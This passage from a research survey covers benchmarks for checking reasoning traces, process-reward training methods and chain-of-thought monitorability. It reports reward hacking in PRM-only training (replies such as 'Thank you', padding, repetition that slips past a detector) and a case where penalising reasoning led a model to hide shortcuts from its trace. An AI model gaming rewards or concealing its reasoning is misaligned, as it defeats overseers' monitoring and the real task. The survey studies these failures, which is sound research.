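*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 2,995 flawed solutions by the kind of reasoning that contains the error. The best process reward model (PRM) scored 68.0. Five critic models scored between 72.6 and 78.3 on errors in verification, such as failing to notice an earlier mistake or replacing it with a new one. These scores are encouraging for long traces, which contain a lot of rechecking, but GPT-4o inserted the errors, and they may be easier to spot than the ones reasoning models make themselves.

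### DeltaBench and o1-style traces

ProcessBench and PRMBench use short, orderly solutions. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, the first test built on o1-style traces. It has 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

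Marking every paragraph would have been too much work, so the researchers had GPT-4 group the paragraphs into sections that each cover one subtask. A trace has 16 sections on average and at most 53. Annotators recorded whether each section was correct, useful, changed strategy or contained reflection (re-examination of earlier work).

Redundant sections made up 27% of the total, and about 68% of the reflections were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. Both figures are probably higher than for typical traces, because the researchers used automatic checks to select traces likely to contain errors. A reflection can seldom count as useful under this definition if its trace ends with a wrong answer.

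The checkers had to find every wrong section. DeltaBench computes F1 from precision and recall for each trace, then averages the scores across traces.

| Checker | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Critic | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
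| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | Critic | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| o1-mini | Critic | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9% |

Even GPT-4-turbo missed over 40% of the sections with errors, and most of the sections it flagged contained no errors. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. o1-mini came last in this table, a few months after it had led ProcessBench by 16 points. Its scores on the two benchmarks measure different things, but its rank among the critics also fell sharply.

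Some of the low scores reflect a failure to do the task as instructed. He and colleagues found that small models distilled from R1 often solved the problem again instead of criticising the trace, while o1-preview tended to assume a trace was correct without examining it thoroughly. A better prompt or training on the task might therefore have raised these scores even if the models got no better at mathematics.

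Critic models did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The performance of process reward models (PRMs) varied less with length, which the researchers attribute to their scoring sections one after another instead of reading the whole trace at once. Most checkers were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors, such as choosing an unsuitable method. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Each line of a bad strategy can be correct, so the checker has to judge the plan as a whole.

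All three models that wrote the traces were worse at criticising their own traces than the others'. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose score was 36% lower on its own traces. This may be because a model that misunderstands a problem while solving it misunderstands it again while checking.

Whether PRMs or critics did better on DeltaBench depends on the cut-off below which a PRM's score counts as an error. Cut-offs from short solutions might not suit long traces, so He and colleagues set theirs at one standard deviation below the mean score across the dataset. In an appendix, they report results with a different cut-off, which they describe as the lowest 5% of scores. With that cut-off, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen PRM reached an F1 of 46.5%, ahead of GPT-4-turbo.

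The researchers reject the second cut-off as too generous to PRMs, because it forces them to flag a fixed share of sections. Its results are also hard to reconcile with its description. Flagging 5% of sections would mean flagging fewer than one per trace, yet the PRM's reported recall is 74% with a precision of only 40%, so the actual cut-off was probably looser than 5%. Either way, the reported gap of almost 12 points between the best critic and the best PRM is not solid evidence that critics are better at long traces.

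### Newer models and harder solutions

These scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended response. Experts marked all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

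The table gives balanced F1 for judging every step and for naming the first error.

| Checker | Type | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Critic | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| o3 | Critic | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Critic | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 62.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 35.5 | 37.3 |
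| Llama-3.3-70B | Critic | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Checkers scored much lower on this benchmark than on ProcessBench. At finding the first error, Qwen's large process reward model fell from 78.3 to 37.3 and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker critics marked almost every step as correct. One open model accepted a step in which Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input.

Pandit and colleagues treat a score of 50 as random guessing. That is reasonable for yes-or-no verdicts on steps, but a checker that guessed the position of the first error in a nine-step solution would usually be wrong, so first-error scores below 50 can still be better than chance. The strict marking rule also makes the step-by-step task easier by letting a checker that finds the first error mark most later steps as wrong because they depend on it.

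Asking checkers to judge every step, then taking the first one they marked wrong, raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. The same method lowered the scores of several weaker models, so developers have to test which prompt suits their checker. More reasoning also helped the open model gpt-oss-120b, whose score on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

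The weakness in self-criticism was less consistent here. Gemini missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, but GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in the others, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

The researchers also conclude that checking is easier than solving, because each model's verdicts agreed with the human marks on a larger share of steps than the model had got right when solving. This is weak evidence, because a checker that passed every step would agree with the human marks on exactly the correct steps, so its agreement rate would equal the solver's success rate. To exceed that rate, a model only has to catch a few errors without raising many false alarms.

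In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on Hard2Verify. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9 on individual steps, a score they regard as saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4. Opus was usually right when it reported an error but missed many real ones. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 had a year earlier. However, the two studies may have used different prompts, and a two-point difference means little with about 200 solutions.

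ProcessBench is largely solved for leading reasoning models, since o1-mini already scored 87.9 in December 2024. It remains useful for comparing small checkers, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. On individual steps in Hard2Verify, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 83 and 86, while the other 2026 models that Wang and colleagues list scored 69 to 74. Models have more room to improve at locating the first error. Wang and colleagues still used DeltaBench as a second test in 2026, but its best-known scores predate every current model, so they are weak evidence of how well the latest critics check long traces. Hard2Verify doesn't measure this, because its solutions are exam-style write-ups with about nine steps each.

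The latest models still struggle with related tasks. When checking advanced proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid ones but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models in October on writing programs to check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 62.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Every model was worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work, accepting between 21% and 70% of the valid work. A checker's overall score doesn't show which kind of mistake it makes more often.

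### False alarms add up

Longer traces cause trouble even for a checker whose accuracy doesn't decline with length. If it wrongly flags each sound section with probability p, independently of the others, then in a sound trace with n sections

probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a solution of seven steps, about the average in ProcessBench, and to the average and longest traces in DeltaBench.

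| False-alarm rate per section | 7 sections | 16 sections | 53 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| 2% | 13% | 28% | 66% |
| 5% | 30% | 56% | 93% |

Even a checker with a false-alarm rate of only 2% per section wrongly flags 28% of sound traces with 16 sections and 66% of those with 53. To flag no more than 5% of the longest sound traces, it would need a rate of about 0.1%. Dividing a trace into more pieces makes a false alarm more likely unless the rate per piece also falls. The traces in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* averaged about 112 paragraphs, and at 2% per paragraph, a checker would wrongly flag 90% of sound traces of that length.

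False alarms are most serious when errors are rare. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 traces, each with 16 sections, and 100 of the traces contain an error. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of sound sections, it will flag about 249 of the 900 sound traces. Even if it catches all 100 faulty traces, 71% of the traces it flags will be sound. A developer who discards every flagged trace will lose more than a quarter of the sound ones.

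In practice, false alarms probably aren't independent. A checker that misreads the question may flag several sections of one trace and none in the next, so more traces would have no false alarms than the formula predicts. But Tyen and colleagues observed the same general effect. The models passed far fewer sound traces when they judged each step separately than when they judged the whole trace at once, and fewer still when they wrote out reasoning for each step. The researchers suspect that each extra judgement is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

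Repeating the check could help if false alarms were random. If each section were checked three times independently and two checks had to agree, a 2% false-alarm rate per section would fall to about 0.12%, and only 6% of sound traces with 53 sections would get a false alarm. But a model tends to repeat its misunderstandings from one check to the next. When Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick checks by the open model gpt-oss-20b, its score hardly changed, while longer reasoning in a single check raised it from 59.7 to 70.9.

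Another approach is to rank the sections and have a person read the most suspicious ones. In DeltaBench, the section that the smaller Qwen PRM scored lowest was wrong in 49% of traces. The five sections it scored lowest included 83% of the errors that five sections could cover, compared with about 31% for five random sections from a trace of 16. Ranking works best when someone already suspects an error, because even a sound trace has a lowest-ranked section.

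### How reliable the human marks are

All of these scores depend on the human marks being right. On simple tasks, they probably are. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on four of the five tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, where Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Annotators agree much less often on hard mathematics. In ProcessBench, three annotators with doctoral-level expertise first marked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers brought in up to two more annotators until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three all agreed on the solutions kept in the benchmark.

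| Problems | Faulty solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because no three of the five annotators agreed. If they discarded faulty Omni-MATH solutions at that rate, the first three annotators agreed on only about a third of the faulty solutions in the original set. The annotators also had reference solutions, which the researchers provided after annotators hesitated over problems they couldn't solve. Removing the disputed solutions makes the remaining marks more trustworthy, but it also makes the benchmark easier than ordinary checking, where nobody removes them first.

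The other benchmarks give less information about agreement. Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each DeltaBench trace, at a cost of about $15 per trace. The researchers had some traces marked more than once to measure consistency, but they don't report the result. Marking the solutions in Hard2Verify took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. The marks went through three rounds of review, but Hard2Verify doesn't report an agreement rate.

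In PRMBench, reviewers checked 10% of the cases and judged the inserted error correct and reasonable in over 92% of those, so several hundred of the 6,216 cases may be flawed. The human score of 83.8 comes from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees, who marked a total of 450 cases. Flawed cases and the volunteers' own mistakes would both lower that score, so a model could exceed it without being better than a careful expert.

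If 5% of the annotators' marks are wrong, a perfect checker scores about 95, and a checker that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can score higher. Differences of a few points between strong models may therefore come from errors in the marks.

Some disagreements come from different standards of justification, not from mistakes about the mathematics. The experts for Hard2Verify marked a true claim as wrong if the solution didn't justify it sufficiently, but the annotators of the physics solutions would have accepted a plausible claim with an incomplete justification. A checker that follows one rule will appear to make errors when scored by the other. Before relying on a published score, a developer should therefore mark a sample of their own traces by the rule they plan to use and measure false alarms and missed errors separately.

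## Rewarding intermediate steps during training

Process rewards are meant to credit the right steps instead of the whole trace. The main obstacle is that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring steps more common, including those that a checker scores highly by mistake. After enough updates, the model may write mostly text that the checker misjudges. A checker that misjudges some steps can still help to choose among finished solutions, because its scores don't change those solutions.

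### How summed step rewards go wrong

With an outcome reward, every token in a wrong solution gets the same blame. A process reward gives the training algorithm a separate number for each step, and the usual way to turn these numbers into credit is to add them up. The return of step t is

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward for step t, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The return includes later rewards because each step affects what the model can do next.

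When step rewards are summed, the total grows with the number of steps. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to every step without a mistake and the discount factor γ is 1. A solution with five useful steps earns 4.5, while twenty filler steps that restate the question or announce a plan earn 18 without solving anything. Each filler step is scored correctly because it contains no mistake.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation*. They trained a PRM on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model for mathematics. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed at step 25. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. The model had learned to write preliminary thinking and leave the problem unsolved.

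The table shows one solution from their training, with negative rewards for steps the PRM scored as wrong. The last column uses PURE, the researchers' own method.

| Step | Content | PRM's reward | Credit when summed | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
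| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing makes the three thinking steps more probable and all six solution steps less probable, even steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored as correct. A model can keep the positive credit by stopping after step 3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that summing also adds up the PRM's mistakes, so a model can be rewarded for steps that the PRM scored too high.

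### Scoring a solution by its worst step

PURE replaces the sum with a minimum. If step w has the lowest reward in a solution of n steps, then

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for steps up to w, and 0 for steps after w

The steps before the worst one share the blame because they led the model to it. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smoother version that multiplies each reward by a weight before the usual summing:

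r*_t = r_t × e^(−r_t/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−r_n/T))

The lowest rewards get the largest weights, and a smaller constant T concentrates more of the weight on the worst step. The table uses T = 1, while the experiments used T = 0.1. All nine steps in the example now become less probable, as they would with an outcome reward, but the probability of the first wrong step falls the most.

The researchers trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems. One reward checked only final answers, another used only the PRM, and the third combined the PRM's scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

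| Starting model | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

On MATH-500, the runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of runs rewarded for answers alone. Combining the two rewards gave the best average for all three models. For the model in the last row, however, the five-point lead over answers alone comes almost entirely from a 40-question contest, on which the combination scored 82.5% and answers alone scored 60.0%. Its average lead on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. The other two models gained more than three points on those four, so combining the rewards probably has some real benefit.

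The researchers also report the best checkpoint from each run, which hides what happened later in the PRM-only runs. In the main PRM-only run, the PRM's reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. A scoring PRM rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't detect that no solution will follow, and a polite phrase contains no error. This kind of reward hacking appeared in every PRM-only experiment. Known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep training stable, because a program that checks replies against those answers rejects ones like "Thank you".

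In another variant, the algorithm compared each solution with the average reward per step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step.

Checking answers didn't prevent every failure. In a run that doubled the weight of the process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive text that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Neither the answer checker nor the process reward model penalised the repetition. When the researchers withheld the reward from repetitive solutions, the model repeated itself in ways that their detector missed.

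### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Under the worst-step rule, twenty filler steps and five useful ones both earn 0.9. Padding no longer pays, but the reward still doesn't distinguish it from real work. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change in the chance of success instead:

progress of step t = q_t − q_(t−1)

Here q_t is the chance that a chosen model, the prover, reaches the right answer when it continues from step t. If we add up the progress of every step in a solution of T steps, the terms in the middle cancel:

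(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (q_T − q_(T−1)) = q_T − q₀

At the end of a solution, q_T is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't, so adding filler steps can't raise the total reward. A filler step that leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged earns no reward.

Rewarding progress can also give a model credit for correcting an error, which first-error labels can't do. In the earlier example of a model that miscounted the multiples of 5, the chance of success fell from 8/8 to 6/8 at the miscount and to 5/8 when the model used the wrong count. It returned to 8/8 when the model corrected the count. The rewards for these three steps would be −0.25, −0.125 and +0.375.

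Setlur and colleagues add progress to the signal from final answers:

reward for step t = Q_t + α × progress of step t

Q_t is the probability that the model being trained will itself go on to reach a correct answer, and α sets the weight of the second term. A useful step can therefore receive credit even if the final answer is wrong.

The effect of the extra term depends on the prover. If the prover is the model in training, the term leads to the same update as the outcome reward alone. A very weak prover fails after nearly every step and a very strong one succeeds after nearly every step, so both give progress close to zero.

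One way to make a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and count any correct attempt as success, which raises its chance of success from q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one, a gap of 15 points. With four attempts, the chances rise to 59% and 19%, and the gap widens to about 40 points. With 32 attempts, they reach 99.9% and 81%, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. In the researchers' search experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32. In reinforcement learning, a prover with two billion parameters worked best even for a model with nine billion.

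The researchers trained Google's Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters on MATH. Progress rewards raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points compared with training on an outcome reward model's scores, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier attempts with automatically labelled PRMs had gained only one or two points. With progress rewards, the two-billion-parameter model also kept more variety in its solutions. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, it solved more problems than it had before reinforcement learning, while the version trained on outcomes solved fewer.

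Rewarding the chance of success itself worked badly. With a strong prover, the model learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could solve the problem from there and the model received the reward.

This is harder to apply to long traces. Xiong and colleagues found that most steps in these traces change the chance of success too little for rollouts to detect reliably. Setlur and colleagues train a verifier to predict progress, which can pool evidence from many similar steps, but they tested it only on short solutions. Their reward also doesn't penalize false steps that don't lower the prover's chances. They accept this because a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps before it finds an answer.

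### Step rewards learned from answers

A PRM needs updating as the model's writing changes during training, which would normally require new step labels in every round. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which needs no step labels because it derives step rewards from final answers alone.

PRIME uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward for a token compares the probabilities that two language models give it:

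r_t = β log(P_reward(token t) / P_reference(token t))

A token's reward is the natural log of the reward model's probability for that token divided by the reference model's, multiplied by a constant β. If β is 1 and the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gives 0.3, the reward is +0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, it is −1.39. A solution's score is the sum of its token rewards. The reference model stays fixed, while the reward model trains on whole solutions, which raises the score when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong.

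In the 2024 study, the researchers trained such a model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 questions. Adding step labels did not further improve the choice among solutions. This result doesn't show whether the token rewards already captured the useful information in the labels or whether a model of this form can't use the labels.

In each round of PRIME, the main model writes several solutions to each question and a program checks the answers. The algorithm updates the reward model on these solutions, then combines the token rewards with the outcome reward to update the main model. Cui and colleagues found it essential to keep updating the reward model on recent solutions. They estimate that rollout labels would have required about ten times as many samples.

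Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards alone and performed 6.9% better. The advantage is less clear across studies. On the benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%. Their model, trained from the same base with rewards only for its answers, averaged 48.3% after training on far fewer problems. The two teams trained their models too differently for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that the gain from token rewards is small compared with the effect of other training choices.

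PRIME can also reward false reasoning, as grading only the final answer can. A false sentence, such as the earlier "there are 2 days in a day", can earn a positive reward if it is more common in solutions with right answers than in those with wrong ones.

### DeepSeek's three reasons for dropping PRMs

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing R1 but gave up on them for training. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons: it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, and a learned reward inevitably leads to reward hacking. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It added that its failures don't rule out using PRMs to produce effective reasoning models.

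Later methods mostly avoid the first problem rather than solve it. PRIME rewards tokens, so it doesn't need steps, and Setlur and colleagues cut their short solutions at line breaks. The problem remains for raw traces, where the location of a cut can change the verdict. The single enormous steps in the PURE experiments also show that a model in training can change where its steps begin and end.

The second reason also still holds for long traces, since even good checkers miss errors and raise false alarms. PRIME and progress rewards avoid judging correctness at all. Another option is to reward qualities that are easier to judge. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained models on abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some evidence. Their reward has three equal parts:

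reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

A program checks the answer. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, determines what share of the question's details the trace addresses. It also scores the direction of reasoning, giving 1 if the trace reasons from evidence to explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation, and 0.5 if the direction is mixed. The researchers chose these two measures partly because a model can't easily raise its scores by writing more or hedging.

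In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model must choose whether he had wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correctness chose the star and invented a reflection in the water to explain it. The model trained on all three parts connected the fountain with throwing coins and chose the penny.

Across four models with four to eight billion parameters and 11 unseen tasks, the combined reward beat rewarding correctness alone by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The formula gives 0.67 to a wrong answer with perfect scores for coverage and direction but only 0.33 to a right answer with zero for both, so training could have favoured well-presented wrong answers. Accuracy nevertheless rose on every task.

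A developer can also train a model on pairs of steps instead of on scores. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first teaches a model to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. It then shows the model a wrong step and teaches it to prefer correcting that step to continuing from it. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were small. Average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed at 63.9% after the first stage and rose to 64.5% after the second, or 65.2% when the corrections included explanations by GPT-4o.

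DeepSeek's third reason has the strongest support. Hacking appeared whenever Cheng and colleagues relied on the PRM alone, and both PURE and PRIME depend on checked answers to guide training. DeepSeek had similar trouble with the learned reward models it used to train R1 for general helpfulness. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to hacking.

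"Inevitably" may still be too strong for a learned reward that developers keep updating or combine with a reward for correct answers. DeepSeek later used a learned verifier to reward proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. But the tests of PURE, PRIME and progress rewards used models with at most nine billion parameters, and PURE limited solutions to 8,192 tokens. R1-Zero has about 75 times as many parameters as the largest of these models and could write solutions eight times as long as PURE allowed. These studies don't overturn DeepSeek's judgement about the drawbacks and benefits at that scale.

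### Whether step data are necessary in principle

Developers might not need step data if an algorithm can work out the value of each step from outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia et al., 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps.

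The result is surprising because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with length, and so would the data required if learning from outcomes meant sampling most of them. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are over a million complete solutions but only 40 separate choices. Outcomes can reveal the value of individual steps, much as a shopper who sees only the totals on receipts can work out the price of each item, given enough receipts with different combinations.

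Coverage means that the data must include the kinds of steps that good solutions need. A model that never solves a problem can't learn from its outcomes which steps would have helped, so step labels could be most valuable on these problems.

The polynomial factor may also be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step trace could need 10,000 times as much data without contradicting the theorem.

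The paper also proves that, where a verifier or rollouts are available, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. Advantage here means progress, and the cancellation shown earlier helps explain the result. Total progress equals the outcome minus q₀, and q₀ depends only on the question, so the solutions with the most progress are the ones with right answers. The theorem is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' finding that some provers are useless, because it is about which solutions score best, while their experiments measured how quickly training finds them.

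The paper suggests that any practical gap between process and outcome training comes from the algorithms, not from a basic lack of information in outcomes. That is plausible, but developers have to use the algorithms they have. The theorem compares how much data the two methods need, so it doesn't cover how much computation each needs or the hacking of a learned reward. It also treats the outcome as the goal, whereas someone who needs every step to be true needs information that a right answer may not contain.

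More step data doesn't always help either. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a simplified model that learns by imitating the steps of a calculation. When each problem came with few examples, adding more step data at first made long reasoning less accurate, but eventually stabilised it.

### Penalties on what a trace contains

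If the reward for correct steps is well designed, a model can earn more of it by reasoning better. A penalty on unwanted content is different because the model can avoid it just by leaving that content out of the trace.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

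R1's training included pressure of this kind. For general questions, DeepSeek's helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its safety reward covered the entire response, including the chain of thought. The safety reward could teach a model to leave unsafe ideas out of its chain of thought as well as its answer.

Training can make traces less revealing even when the penalty applies only to outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because each token depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace may make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. The researchers tested two countermeasures, which improved both monitoring and task performance compared with ordinary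 training.

Rewarding right answers can instead make reasoning traces easier to monitor. OpenAI argues that outcome training in effect searches for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer, so they should contain reasoning that matters. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found gains in monitorability from such training, which probably occur because the model settles into narrower and more predictable patterns of reasoning. The gains were negligible on very hard training problems, and training with longer contexts could reduce them even when it improved accuracy, so they are unreliable for models that write long traces.

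### Rewarding traces for being informative

Bakker and Anwar's 2026 proposal, described earlier, rewards a trace for making the model's output easier to predict. This reverses the incentive created by Google's accidental penalty. Suppose a model cheats on half of its programming tasks. Without the trace, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model cheated on a given task. If the traces let the reader predict cheating with 90% accuracy, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, and the reward is the reduction, about 0.53. If the traces look the same whether or not the model cheats, the reward is zero.

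*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that shared information between a trace and the output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring to work. The monitor may fail to extract the information or may make poor use of it. If a model wrote "blue" in its trace whenever it cheated, the trace would be perfectly informative, but a monitor without the code couldn't use it to detect the cheating.

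The paper proposes two training objectives. One directly rewards traces that make a monitor's verdicts more accurate, which requires knowing what the model did. The other uses shared information and needs no labels. Both are process rewards because they depend on the trace, but neither checks whether its steps are correct. A trace full of errors can reveal a lot about the wrong answer that follows, so a developer who wants sound reasoning would need to reward that separately.

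### What developers have disclosed

Most published experiments with process rewards use small open models. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues still described outcome reward models as dominating conventional training. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews the training details that developers of open-weight models have released, to find which practices might affect the models' traces. This kind of review is much harder to do for the leading commercial models.

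OpenAI has said the most about whether it rewards intermediate steps. Pachocki said that OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning process. Google has said that it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which is a narrower claim because it doesn't rule out rewarding correct steps.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the full set of rewards for their current models, so outsiders can't tell whether a PRM helps select training data, or whether a model grades the steps of proofs and other work that has no short answer to check. Even a clear policy doesn't fully show what happened in training. Google's penalty, for example, reached the model's reasoning by mistake.

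## Proofs and programs that can be checked without the trace

A developer can require an output that a person or program can check in full, without judging the trace that led to it. The model can then guess, backtrack and make mistakes, as long as no mistake survives in the output. This approach is attractive when traces are very long. The news site Novaknown reports in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) that Anthropic's model produced 14 million output tokens in October 2026 while finding an algorithm that refuted a famous hypothesis in computer science. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 700 hours.

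### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. A theorem starts as a goal, and the author writes commands called tactics that reduce it to smaller goals until none remain. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that Lean checks each tactic separately, so a tactic that raises no error is a sound step even if the proof fails later.

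Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The first tactic might split the goal into two cases, n even and n odd. If the proof covers only the even case, Lean reports that the odd case is still unproved. Critic models often miss gaps like this, but Lean always catches them. The language also fixes where each tactic begins and ends, so nobody has to decide how to divide the proof into steps.

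Lean has loopholes that a reviewer must rule out. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean accept the claim temporarily, or add an unproved axiom. Lean has also had a soundness bug. But Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes bugs as a smaller worry than the chance that someone has coded the wrong theorem.

Formal proofs can be far longer than written ones, partly because Lean requires details that people leave out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a proof that combines some bitwise operations. An earlier post on the proof didn't mention that these operations run in polynomial time, because that is obvious, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026)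 describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that this theorem is the one the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

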